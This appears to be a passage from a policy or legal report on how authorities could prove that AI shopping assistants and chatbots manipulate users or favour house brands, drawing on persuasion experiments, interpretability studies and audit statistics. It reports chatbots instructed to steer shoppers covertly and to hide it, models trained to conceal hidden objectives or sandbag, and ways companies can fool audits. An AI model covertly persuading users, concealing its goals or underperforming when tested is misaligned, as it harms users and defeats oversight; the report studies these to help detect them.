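A shopping experiment comes closer to the decisions that consumer law usually protects. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book from a catalogue of about 5,500. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Because the books were marked at random, the sponsored ones were on average no better than the others, so any extra selections must have come from how the service presented them.

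| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search engine with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first, described neutrally | 26.8% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% |

The chatbots ran on five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and the results did not differ significantly between them. Without labels, only 22% of the people the chatbot tried to persuade said they had noticed any steering. That fell to 15% when the chatbot also hid its intent. In an unfairness case, these figures would help an authority answer the argument that shoppers could have protected themselves, since people can't easily avoid an influence they haven't noticed.

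The results for labels are a problem for authorities that see disclosure as the remedy. Salvi and colleagues found that labels did not significantly reduce the share of people who chose a sponsored book, though the published standard errors are consistent with anything from a cut of about 12 percentage points to a rise of about 1. This comparison is also less secure than the others because the researchers recruited the labelled group some weeks after the unlabelled one. Still, more than half of the people who saw the labels chose a sponsored book. A company could disclose everything and still steer most of its customers, and an authority would then have to argue undue influence instead of a misleading omission.

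The experiment is less informative about injury. Afterwards, people could keep their book or take a dollar instead. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant difference between the groups, and Salvi and colleagues infer that the chatbots had generated real conviction. The result is weak evidence that nobody was worse off, although a company would cite it as proof. Most people in every group preferred one dollar to a book that cost about $7 on average, so their choices were unlikely to reveal that some shoppers had ended up with a slightly worse book. Nobody had paid for the books either, so the experiment could not measure overcharging.

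The researchers then told participants which books had been sponsored and let them decide again. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the three persuasion groups and by 1 point in the search group. This suggests that sponsorship was material to some people's choices, but the fall was just as large among people who had already seen the labels. They may have been reacting to the news that they had taken part in a study of manipulation.

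The result shows what a retailer could do with current models, but no retailer is known to have given its assistant the instructions used here. An authority would still have to find such instructions, or their effects, in the retailer's own product.

### Google DeepMind's test of its own model

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) measured both manipulative language and its effects. The Google DeepMind team ran nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with the model, which had a hidden goal of moving them towards one side. In one version, the researchers told the model to use specific manipulative techniques. In another, they gave it the goal without the techniques and told it not to deceive. A control group read one-sided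 information cards instead.

A language model then checked the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to guilt, false promises and invented urgency. It detected at least one cue in 30.3% of responses when the tested model had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8% when the tested model did not.

The explicit instructions changed far fewer minds than they should have if counting cues were a good way to predict effects. In the policy studies, they made no significant difference, although both versions of the model moved people more than the cards did. In the investment studies, the instructions made the model more effective only at strengthening views that already leaned toward its position. They made more difference for supplements, where the model without them strengthened people's existing preferences less than the cards did.

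Individual cues were also not consistently associated with success. Participants were less likely to come around to the model's view when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it disparaged other groups. These are correlations and were not corrected for multiple comparisons. The model may also have used fear and guilt when someone was already resisting.

Ordinary persuasion could also have produced the effects. Akbulut and colleagues counted any change of belief or behaviour, whatever its cause, and they cite earlier trials in which models persuaded voters mainly with relevant facts and evidence. An authority could therefore have strong evidence that a chatbot changes people's minds without having shown that it manipulates them.

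Results also varied by country. Results in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a European authority should be wary of relying on an American trial.

The 8.8% could count against a company under Article 5 because it shows that a model with a commercial or political goal may use manipulative techniques that nobody asked for. A company that had seen such a result in its own tests and sold the product unchanged would struggle to argue that the manipulation was incidental or that it had taken appropriate measures. The authority would still have to prove significant harm, and Akbulut and colleagues explain that no ethical experiment can deliberately cause it. Participants in their study could lose at most a bonus of a few dollars.

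### From a high score to a legal finding

Suppose an authority has found that a companion app answers 37% of goodbyes manipulatively. It first needs to know how often users say goodbye. De Freitas and colleagues found goodbyes in 12% to 23% of conversations in three other sets of chatbot conversations. If the app hosts a million conversations a month and a fifth of them include a goodbye, users receive about 74,000 manipulative replies a month. Each reply adds about 44 seconds to the conversation, averaged over the five tactics in the experiment. The total is around 900 hours a month, or just over three seconds per conversation when averaged over all million.

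That is much less alarming than 37%, but the average may hide a higher rate among the users of most concern. Goodbyes were more common in longer conversations, and in some of the data they appeared in over half of the longest ones. The users most attached to their companions may therefore receive most of the replies. Chat logs could settle this because they record who received the replies, how often and when. Benchmarks and audits that use invented users cannot supply that information.

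Logs are less reliable for proving effects. Heavy users say more goodbyes, receive more manipulative replies and probably spend more money anyway, so a correlation between replies and spending would be weak evidence that the replies increased spending. The company's own experiments would be better evidence. If it had randomly given some users a plain goodbye and others a plea to stay, the results would show how much extra time and money real customers spent because of the plea, over months instead of minutes. If the company then chose the plea because of those results, its records of the experiment would also be evidence of purpose.

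Such an experiment might almost be enough under the directive, though the authority would also have to show a departure from professional diligence. A US unfairness case would need proof of injury too. It is doubtful that extra minutes in a chat would count as injury, but paying for a subscription one would not otherwise have bought is a much stronger example. The retailer with the shopping assistant would hold similar evidence in its records of returns, refunds and prices paid. It could also point to benefits, since people in the book experiment who used a chatbot were more satisfied with the experience than those who used search.

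Psychological harm is the hardest to document from a company's files. A chat log can show that a user talked about suicide and that the chatbot urged them to stay online, but not what happened to the user afterwards or what would have happened without the app. To establish either, an authority would need medical records, testimony from families or a long-term study of users.

A low score doesn't prove that a product is free of manipulation either. In the book experiment, people were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot raised doubts about the other books or described them in a few flat words. Neither behavior is among DarkBench's categories or Google DeepMind's eight cues, and outright falsehoods were rare. An evaluator who knew which products were sponsored could look for this kind of steering by comparing the descriptions. Chatbots told to persuade wrote on average 67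 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one, but the gap fell to 29 when they were also told to hide the persuasion.

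## Whether findings inside a model show cause or purpose

A swap test can show that the retailer's name makes the shopping assistant more likely to recommend a kettle, but the retailer can still dispute why. Interpretability researchers look for the reason in the model's computations. Some of their methods find only correlations, while others give a causal result by changing something inside the model and measuring what happens.

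### Feature attribution and probes

Feature attribution scores each part of an input, most simply by how much the output changes when that part is removed. If the assistant recommends the retailer's kettle in 70 of 100 runs with the seller's name in the listing and in 45 of 100 without it, the name scores 25 points. This score measures the name's causal effect for that listing only, and doesn't show how the model computes its recommendations. The score also depends on what replaces the name, because a listing with no seller is unusual and could itself change the output.

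Faster methods estimate the scores from gradients, which measure how the output would respond to a tiny change in the numbers that represent each word. A gradient can be near zero for an important word if the model is nearly certain of its answer. An analyst who uses gradients should therefore check the highest scores by changing the text and running the model again.

A probe works on the activations. Let h be the list of activations at one layer while the model reads a listing. The probe computes

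p = σ(w·h + b)

where p is the estimated probability that the retailer owns the listing, w and b are numbers the probe learns from labelled examples, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Even if the probe is right about 98% of new listings, that is only a correlation, and an unsurprising one when the listing states the seller's name. The probe may also have learned to detect something that goes with ownership, such as the retailer's warehouse. To find out, the analyst can test it on rivals' goods that ship from the same warehouse.

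Probes can also raise false alarms. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) found in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that probes were better than tests from outside the model at detecting models that hid their abilities, but harmless quirks such as double negatives also triggered the probes.

### Sparse autoencoders

A probe finds only what the analyst thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions, often tens of thousands, and rewrites each set of activations as a sum of a few of them:

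h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Each d is a direction, which researchers call a feature, and each z is its strength. Nearly all the strengths are zero for any given word. Researchers then label a feature by reading the passages that activate it most, or have a language model do so. In the assistant, this might reveal an unsuspected feature that is active on house-brand listings.

The label is a guess based on a correlation. The dictionary is only an approximation of the model, so the retailer's expert could train a different dictionary and find different features. A company can similarly respond to one surrogate model by presenting another.

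### Activation patching and steering

Activation patching gives a causal result. The analyst runs the same request twice, once with the retailer as the seller and once with a rival. She then repeats the rival's run but copies in selected activations from the retailer's run. Suppose the assistant recommends the kettle 70% of the time under the retailer's name and 40% under the rival's, and copying the activations raises the rival's figure to 64%. The copied activations then account for this share of the gap:

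(64 − 40) / (70 − 40) = 80%

She can also delete whatever the activations contain along the probe's direction by replacing h with h − (w·h)w, where w is that direction scaled to length 1. If this reduces the gap between the two names from 30 points to 3, while deleting a random direction reduces it only to 29, the recommendation depends on the signal that the probe found.

Testing for an ownership signal inside the model could catch a case that a swap test misses, in which the assistant infers ownership from a warehouse code. If the signal stays active after the evaluator changes the seller's name, and removing the signal changes the recommendation, the code is acting as a stand-in for ownership. The analyst would still have to check that the signal doesn't represent delivery speed instead.

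Interventions have their own weaknesses. Deleting a signal may put the model in a state that never occurs in normal use, and other parts of the network may compensate for the loss.

In steering, the analyst adds a direction to the model's activations while it generates an answer. If adding the ownership direction makes the assistant recommend more house-brand goods, the direction can influence recommendations, but this doesn't prove that the assistant relies on it without steering. Removing the direction is a better test for a legal case, because the dispute is about what the product ordinarily does.

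### A planted preference for a dessert

*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (Wu and Che, 2026) describes the experiment closest to the kettle case. Wu and Che fine-tuned two open models, Mistral and Qwen, to promote a fictional dessert brand called Lunaria Mousse. They trained other versions to express enthusiasm for Ptolemy's astronomy or the Flying Spaghetti Monster.

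To find the planted behaviour, they built a shared dictionary of features from four other models. They then subtracted everything this dictionary could explain about the target model and trained a sparse autoencoder on what was left. The feature for the planted objective ranked first in all six runs. On Mistral, the best matching feature from an ordinary sparse autoencoder ranked twelfth.

Then, while the models wrote their answers, Wu and Che suppressed six of the directions they had found. The share of answers that expressed the planted objective fell from 100% to zero. An authority would hope to show roughly the same effect in the retailer's assistant.

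The result is less conclusive than it looks because suppression can make answers generic, as Wu and Che acknowledge, and a model that gives generic answers will also stop mentioning a dessert. Their matched control answers never contained the planted objective, so those controls can't rule out this explanation. In the kettle case, the analyst would need to show that the assistant still gave sensible, specific advice after she removed the signal.

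The researchers also knew what they were looking for, because they ranked features by comparing answers that showed the planted objective with answers that did not. The method highlights only what the reference models lack. If all of them favour famous brands, it would not highlight the same bias in the retailer's assistant.

### Anthropic's search for a hidden objective

In 2025 Anthropic tested whether investigators could find a model's objective without being told what it was. Its researchers trained a model to exploit systematic biases in reward models, the automated graders that developers use in training, and to conceal that it was doing so. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) recounts how four human teams then investigated the model. Three teams could examine the weights and the training data, and all three found the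 objective. The fourth could only send the model prompts and did not find it.

The exercise is the best-known evidence for inside access, but only one team worked without that access. The other three received the weights and the training data together, so the exercise doesn't show how much they learned from the model's internals and how much from reading the data. This matters for the retailer's assistant because reading the data might not help there. Parikh found almost no trace of a favoured brand in one model's training examples.

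A much larger experiment gives a less favourable picture of interpretability. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours and trained them not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. A run counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a second model to write varied openings, which the target then continued as plain text, outside the usual chat format. Sparse autoencoders helped little overall. Steering the models towards honesty reduced the success rate to 22.3%, partly because steered models often admitted to faults they did not have. If an authority presented a steered model's "confession" in court, the defendant could object that it might be false for the same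 reason.

One of the hidden behaviours was a subtle bias towards self-promotion, and the agent reliably found it through ordinary conversation. This suggests an authority investigating favouritism should start with outside tests. But the most successful tools in the experiment need more control than a public chat page offers, such as the ability to choose the first words of the model's answer. An authority might therefore need the company's help to use them, even though they don't involve looking at the weights.

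Tools that look inside the model helped in some cases. The agent noticed one model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, whose features led it to questions about AI policy. With two of the tools that work from outside the model, it noticed the bias in 15 of 16 runs. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, which is well behind current models, and Sheshadri and colleagues think a more capable agent might make better use of what the tools reveal.

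### Whether individual neurons have clear meanings

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argues that this view is mostly wrong. He estimates that about 90% of neurons in one open model have one main job, if each neuron's positive and negative activations are counted separately. He calls the argument a working hypothesis.

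If he is right, one of the retailer's objections would no longer apply. Neurons are part of the product, so an authority that relied on them would not have to defend a second network trained to approximate it. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had already found that a model can be described with about as few neurons as sparse autoencoder features, and they used neurons to trace circuits.

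Two papers from November 2026 support parts of the argument with interventions. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the expert layers of one open model, which raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of what each neuron does. Using these descriptions, a judge model could distinguish passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

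A legal case would need stricter standards than these. Telling a relevant passage from random text is easy compared with telling a neuron for "sold by this retailer" from one for "well-known household brand". A researcher might reasonably treat those two as the same function, but the whole dispute in the kettle case could depend on the difference.

An explanation of a model's behaviour could also be too long for a court to follow, even if every part is readable. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a pseudonymous forum reply, reports tests of 23 open models that measured how many neurons each needed to keep its predictions almost unchanged. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed about 14,000 for each word or part of a word, and the largest about 286,000. A single recommendation may depend on far fewer. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually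 requires changing many neurons, so switching off one "retailer" neuron might have no visible effect even if the assistant does favour the house brand.

The most practical use of interpretability for an authority may be comparing two versions of a model. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. If the retailer had fine-tuned an open model, an authority with the fine-tuned weights could look for what the retailer's training had changed.

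### How much the conclusion depends on the analyst

Mahale's study examined whether competent analysts reach the same conclusion about a circuit. It used GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, and a standard task in which the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name.

He listed seven choices an analyst has to make, including how to disable a connection, how to score the result and how large a circuit to keep. Every option came from a published implementation, and he fixed the plan before running the main analysis. One of the seven search procedures crashed on every attempt, which left 15,840 combinations of settings. Of these, 8,279 produced no circuit that met the threshold, so the results come from the other 7,561.

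A fixed program turned each circuit into a statement of the kind a company might file under the EU's AI Act. The statement gave the part of the model that did most of the work (early, middle or late layers) and how widely the work was spread. There were nine different statements. If n of the N combinations gave a particular statement, the share of pairs that disagreed is

F = 1 − Σ n(n − 1) / N(N − 1)

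where the sum runs over the nine statements. F was 73.2%. The most common statement, which attributed the behaviour to early layers and many components, accounted for 41.1% of the combinations. The second most common, at 28.5%, attributed it to late layers and few components. Mahale would accept such a statement for filing only if at least 80% of defensible analyses agreed on it, and he also considers stricter thresholds of 90% and 95%.

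He then tried to make the disagreement go away:

| What the analysts have in common | Pairs that disagree |
|---|---|
| Only the model and the task | 73.2% |
| The same way of scoring the result | 59.4% |
| Statements that leave out how widely the work is spread | 57.3% |
| Circuits of the same size | 27.5% |
| Circuits of the same size, and statements that leave out the spread | 27.1% |

The 27.1% figure (95% interval 25.5% to 28.6%) understates disagreement among smaller circuits, because it includes circuits with 5,000 or more connections, which always produced the same statement. Those circuits cover so much of the model that the statement can vary little. Among smaller circuits of equal size, between 34% and 58% of pairs disagreed.

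The circuits were not interchangeable, because they gave right answers on different examples, with almost no more agreement than chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.015). This weakens the possible defence that they were different descriptions of the same mechanism, although that defence is compatible with how few connections they shared (4% or less for half of all pairs).

At a fixed size, 27.5% of pairs of circuits disagreed, compared with 42.3% for randomly chosen circuits of that size. Circuit analysis therefore found something real about the model, but not consistently enough for two experts to be likely to agree.

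Mahale does not claim that the result holds for larger models or other tasks, and he had planned but not yet run a replication on a second model. For a competition case, it matters more whether his statements resemble anything an authority would need to prove. Courts are unlikely to care whether early or late layers favour the retailer's kettle. Two analysts could disagree about that and still agree that removing the ownership signal closes the gap between the sellers. Mahale did not test claims of that kind, which may be more stable.

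An authority could use his procedure to check. It would list the defensible settings in advance, run the removal test under all of them and report how many gave the same answer. If 190 of 200 analyses showed the gap closing, the retailer's expert could not defeat the finding by choosing other settings. If only 110 did, the authority would learn before the hearing that the finding depended heavily on the choice of settings.

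More computing power might not solve the problem. Mahale builds on work by Méloux and colleagues, who found that a behaviour can have more than one explanation that meets the field's own criteria. Two experts could then present conflicting circuits and both be right, much as in the Trivago case.

### The model's mechanism and the company's intent

Researchers often call a tendency that training has produced the model's "objective", and a court could easily mistake that word for evidence of the company's intent. In the experiments on hidden objectives, the developers' intent was known because the researchers had deliberately planted the behaviour themselves. An authority starts with the behaviour and has to work out whether the developer intended it.

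Training on old sales data could leave the same ownership signal in the retailer's assistant as training on deliberately slanted examples. If the retailer bought the underlying model from another company, the preference for its brand might have been there before the retailer did anything. Removing the signal would change the recommendations in the same way in each case, so the test would not show where the preference came from.

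Interpretability can still help an authority decide which documents to request. Suppose the retailer saved one version of the model on 3 March and another on 17 March, and only the later one has an ownership signal that affects recommendations. The authority can ask for the records of the training run between those dates. They might show a routine update with last year's sales, or they might include a set of examples that an employee had labelled "house brand uplift". The finding inside the model would be the same in both cases, but the second set of records would be much stronger evidence of intent.

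The documents have to show what particular people knew and decided. Instructions for choosing training examples might show this, and so might messages in which managers approved the launch.

Most claims an authority might bring do not require proof of intent, but the Commission can fine a company under EU competition law or the DMA only if it acted intentionally or negligently. An authority might argue that a retailer was negligent because it never checked how often its assistant recommended the house brand, since that check takes little effort and is well understood. It would be much harder to argue that a retailer was negligent because it did not search the model's activations.

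A company's own interpretability report can also serve as documentary evidence. If the retailer's engineers had reported to managers that an ownership signal was raising house-brand sales, the authority could use the report to show what the managers had been told. For that purpose, it would hardly matter whether another analyst would have found the same circuit.

### Lead, corroboration or proof

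Interpretability is already good enough to provide leads. If an analyst finds a feature for the retailer's warehouse code, an investigator knows what to vary in the next outside test and which engineers to interview. The main argument against starting with interpretability is that outside tools found more of the planted behaviours in *AuditBench* and are usually easier to get.

Removing a signal inside the model can also corroborate a behavioural test, particularly when the company has offered a specific innocent explanation. If the retailer attributes a 30-point gap to fast delivery, the authority's expert can predict the result under each explanation before running the test. If the gap remains after the expert removes the delivery signal but disappears after the expert removes the ownership signal, the retailer's explanation looks much weaker. That could be valuable in an EU court, where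 a plausible alternative explanation may defeat a case that rests only on observed conduct. The expert would need to show that the assistant still worked normally after each removal, and a second analyst should be able to get the same result with other reasonable settings.

An internal finding is poor proof on its own. An authority can show that the assistant treats the house brand better by counting recommendations, but to establish why, it would need an error rate that a judge could assess under Daubert, and few exist. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) cites one for a related kind of audit, in which an AI agent had the fine-tuning data and could query the model before and after fine-tuning. The agent flagged 56.2% of its audits of eight harmful fine-tunes, at a threshold that gave 1% false positives. But the false-positive rate came from repeated audits of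 only five harmless models, so it is weak evidence of how often the method would wrongly flag a new one.

The retailer might defend itself by reporting that its engineers had used interpretability tools to search for an ownership signal and found nothing. This would be weak evidence because such searches often fail. Even with the best tool in *AuditBench*, the agent missed the planted behaviour in 42% of runs. The retailer would have a much stronger defence if a swap test on a thousand real shopping requests showed no meaningful gap.

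## Whether results can be repeated, and whether the company can shape them

Suppose an authority tests the retailer's shopping assistant in March and finds that it favours the house brand. The retailer's expert repeats the test in September and finds no such preference. The results may differ by chance, or because the retailer updated the assistant for unrelated reasons. The retailer may also have changed how the assistant answers when someone tests it. A court would treat these explanations very differently, so the authority needs a way to tell them apart.

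### Why an honest repeat can give a different result

A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same request can produce different recommendations a minute later. For *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (2026), Jack, Lehman and colleagues put 50 commercial questions to an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model, 30 times each within a day. They divided the number of brands that two answers shared by the number that appeared in either. This ratio averaged between 0.50 and 0.61, depending on the model and its settings. If the lists were equally long, roughly a quarter to a third of the brands on one list were missing from the other.

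Rewording the question made much more difference. When the team asked for the "top" software instead of the "best", or turned a question into a request, the overlap fell to 0.288 (95% interval 0.215 to 0.361), close to the 0.33 between the two companies' models answering the same question. Adding a detail, such as the buyer's country, reduced the overlap to 0.135. Having the models reason for longer didn't help. The AI judges that extracted the brands often disagreed with each other, which would lower all of these scores, but it would affect reruns and rewordings alike.

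Results also depend on the kind of question. When Parikh asked models to name a brand, each gave its own most common answer 89% of the time. When he asked for a recommendation and then for a single pick, that brand's share fell to 31%. The most common brand across all the models changed in 26 of 42 categories. For search engines, it changed from Google to DuckDuckGo. Two experts could therefore honestly report opposite results about Google if they used different kinds of question.

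A swap test is less vulnerable to this because both runs use the same wording. But the gap between their results may be larger with some wordings than others, so the evaluator still needs to test many wordings.

Live web results also change. When Jack and colleagues reran their questions, the overlap between the websites a model consulted for the same question ranged from 0.40 to 0.74. When Monaco and colleagues made web search available, GPT used it in 98% of calls and Gemini in 44%, so two runs of a Gemini test may differ because only one used the web. An evaluator can save the pages a model consulted, but can't make the live service use the saved copies.

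Personalisation is difficult to reproduce from outside the company. Monaco and colleagues asked the models each question on its own, then again after each of three short descriptions of a buyer. Two of the descriptions differed only in a sentence about price. This design can measure the effect of a stated budget, but not the effect of three years of purchases on a real account.

The product may also contain instructions that outsiders can't see, which is why GPT-4o's preference for itself disappeared when Lehr and colleagues used the developer interface. Companies that host other developers' models also make choices, such as how random the answers are, and *API-TAIL* (2026) notes that they usually don't document them. A model's name may not identify what a customer gets, either. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites an audit in which a third of the services offering Meta's open Llama models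 deviated from the published weights.

Updates can also make results hard to repeat. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) mentions a 2020 study of political polarisation on Facebook during which the algorithm changed without notice. Developers also retire old versions. One of Parikh's experiments concerned training data rated by a 2024 version of GPT-4o, but he queried a later release and could only approximate the original rater's preferences. An authority is likely to have the same problem if its case reaches trial three years after its test.

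### What 1,000 answers are worth

An evaluator can average out random variation by running the same prompt many times, but she can easily overstate how much evidence the repeated runs provide. Suppose she writes 50 prompts and runs each one 20 times. Each prompt offers two comparable kettles in random order, one from the retailer and one from a rival. A neutral assistant would choose the retailer's kettle about half the time. The assistant being tested chooses it in 540 of the 1,000 answers, or 54%.

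If the 1,000 answers were independent, the 95% interval would be about 50.9% to 57.1%, which excludes 50%. But answers to the same prompt tend to be alike. One prompt might produce the retailer's kettle 18 times out of 20 because it mentions a long guarantee, and another might produce it only 4 times. Survey statisticians have long corrected for this with the design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (2026) applies to language models:

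design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of runs per prompt. The within-prompt correlation, ρ, is the share of all the variation that comes from differences between prompts. If ρ is 0.3, then:

1 + (20 − 1) × 0.3 = 6.7

1,000 / 6.7 ≈ 149

The 1,000 answers give about as much information as 149 independent ones. The interval becomes about 2.6 times as wide (√6.7) and runs from 46% to 62%. It includes 50%, so the evaluator can't rule out that the assistant is neutral.

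The table shows what she would get from other designs if the result were still 54%.

| Design | Answers collected | Worth in independent answers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 prompts, 20 runs each | 1,000 | 149 | 46.0% to 62.0% |
| 50 prompts, 100 runs each | 5,000 | 163 | 46.3% to 61.7% |
| 200 prompts, 5 runs each | 1,000 | 455 | 49.4% to 58.6% |
| 500 prompts, 2 runs each | 1,000 | 769 | 50.5% to 57.5% |

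Running the same 50 prompts five times as often barely helps. No number of repeat runs can give more information than 50 / 0.3, or about 167, independent answers would. Writing more prompts helps much more.

A correlation of 0.3 between answers to the same prompt is realistic. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people AI services name in their answers, found a correlation of 0.258 with about 20 answers per prompt, so its 2,400 answers gave about as much information as 407 independent ones. Monaco and colleagues avoided treating repeated answers as independent by calculating their intervals from the 80 questions they asked, not the 19,200 answers they received.

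New prompts also have to be different enough from each other. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) compared two ways of choosing 100 maths problems for a test. A model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points with one problem from each of 100 templates, and 9.2 points with ten variants of each of ten templates. An evaluator who turns ten shopping requests into 100 by changing the colour of the kettle may learn little more than she would from the original ten. Qiu also found that a small pilot predicted the loss of precision well on average, so an evaluator could use one to check her design before running the full test.

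Scoring has the same problem. If an AI judge rates each conversation for manipulation ten times, the ratings mostly repeat the same mistakes. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports that on one set of questions, ten ratings gave as much information as between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones.

All these corrections assume the authority wants to generalise to other requests. If the case concerned only 50 particular prompts, perhaps ones the retailer had featured in its adverts, only the variation between runs would matter, and the interval would be about 51.4% to 56.6%. An expert should therefore say which requests her interval applies to.

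The retailer's clean result in September needs the same examination, especially if the alleged behaviour is rare. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a test with no failures should change someone's mind. If 520 independent prompts produce no failures, the odds of a true failure rate of 1% rather than 0.5% fall to about a fourteenth of their previous value. The odds of a rate of 1 in 1,000 rather than 1 in 2,000 fall only to 77% of theirs. A clean test of that size could be good evidence that an assistant doesn't routinely push the house brand, but almost worthless evidence about dangerous advice that a chatbot gives once in several thousand conversations.

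### When the company knows about the test

Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that could recognise an official emissions test. The software kept the pollution controls fully on during the test, but some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides on the road. Researchers at West Virginia University noticed the difference by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unexpected driving conditions for more than a year before admitting the deception in September 2015. The FTC later sued the company for advertising the cars as "clean diesel".

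Repeating the official test would have produced the same false result. Only a different kind of test exposed the discrepancy, and even then Volkswagen could offer innocent explanations until it admitted what the software did.

Online services can do something similar without changing the product. Godinot and colleagues cite a 2025 Reuters report about Meta's Ad Library, a public tool for searching adverts. According to the report, Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators searched for when investigating scam adverts. It then ran the same searches and deleted what it found, so the regulators saw fewer scams.

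A company may need to falsify very few answers to pass a test. Godinot and colleagues calculate that with 400 queries split evenly between two groups, changing two answers can hide a gap of one percentage point. By the same calculation, hiding a 6-point preference for the retailer's name would take 12.

One remedy is for the authority to include check questions, whose true answers it already knows from using the public service. If the company falsifies 12 of 400 answers and can't recognise the check questions, the authority would catch it about 46% of the time with 20 check questions and about 95% of the time with 100. Godinot and colleagues also propose hiding all the audit questions in a much larger set. The company answers the full set, and a cryptographic method lets the auditor retrieve the answers she needs without revealing which ones they are. If the 400 questions were hidden among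 4,000, the company would have to falsify roughly 120 answers instead of 12.

This protocol is for systems that give a fixed yes or no to each input. A shopping assistant's answers vary even when the company changes nothing, so one changed answer would prove nothing and the authority would have to compare rates across many answers. The company would also know that an audit was under way and could answer all 4,000 questions with a cleaner version of the assistant. Even with a hidden sample, the authority would not detect this unless it also compared the answers with those from the public service.

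An authority can run the equivalent of the Volkswagen road test by using the public service through accounts that look like ordinary shoppers'. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) applies this idea to paid developer access. Its prompts are meant to be indistinguishable from normal traffic, so that the provider can't spot them and send them to a different model. But an authority that tests in secret gives up the logs and controlled settings that the company could provide.

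An authority that accepts special access from the company should therefore check that it gets the same system as the public. The simplest check is to send the same requests to both versions. Suppose the public assistant recommends the house brand in 54% of 1,000 distinct requests, and the version provided to the authority does so in 47%. Chance alone would produce a difference this large in fewer than one in 500 tests. The retailer would then have to explain the difference.

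Researchers have also developed general tests of whether two services run the same model, but these are less reliable than a court might assume. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) examined a test with a 5% false-alarm rate. When a provider answered 20% of requests with a different model, the test detected the substitution only about 5% of the time, no better than chance. The test could also flag honest providers, because different software can make the same model behave differently. *API-TAIL* is designed to allow for such differences, but the auditor needs a copy of the model's weights to use it. *One Token Is Enough* describes a method that needs only one-word answers and relies on each model's characteristic biases, such as which numbers it picks most often when asked for a random one. None of these methods would reveal every change in the retailer's instructions, so comparing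 recommendations directly is usually more relevant to a case about favouritism.

### Choosing a favourable model or explanation

A company can also influence the result before any audit begins by choosing among models that perform equally well. Suppose the retailer trains 200 versions of its ranking model, and 15 of them predict purchases with about the same accuracy. It picks the one that leads to the most sales of house-brand kettles. If an auditor asks why, the retailer can truthfully say that it searched for an accurate model and chose one.

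In *Adversarial Multiplicity*, Chou, Huynh and colleagues (2026) took four standard datasets of decisions about people, such as whether to lend to them, and searched thousands of ordinary models for one that reversed a particular person's result. Allowing accuracy to fall by at most 1%, they found such a model for 4.6% of people in one dataset and 48.5% in another. When they required the models to do well on several measures at once, the range fell to between 3.4% and 35.0%. By editing finished models directly, they reversed the decision for all but one of the people they considered.

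What an auditor can catch depends on what the company has to disclose:

| What the auditor receives | A model the company edited directly | A model the company picked from many |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation and outputs | Missed | Missed |
| The above, plus the chance to send its own queries | Missed | Missed |
| The above, plus training data and code | Caught | Missed |
| The above, plus a search plan registered in advance | Caught | Caught |

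Even an auditor with full inside access would not detect that the company had picked this model over other versions, because the model does come from the disclosed code and data. The auditor has no record of the versions the company rejected.

Damages estimates may be vulnerable in the same way. Chou and colleagues used wildfire models to estimate how much of the risk of extreme fire growth in California was due to climate change. Their reference model gave an estimate of 32%, but by choosing among models of nearly equal accuracy, they could get estimates from −11% to 48%. With stricter accuracy checks, the range was 1% to 32%, still wide enough to change a damages award. An economist hired by either side to estimate how many sales rivals lost to a biased assistant would face similar choices.

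All of this work used fairly small models that make predictions from tables of data. It is unknown whether the same percentages would apply to a shopping assistant, though its developer also has many versions to choose from.

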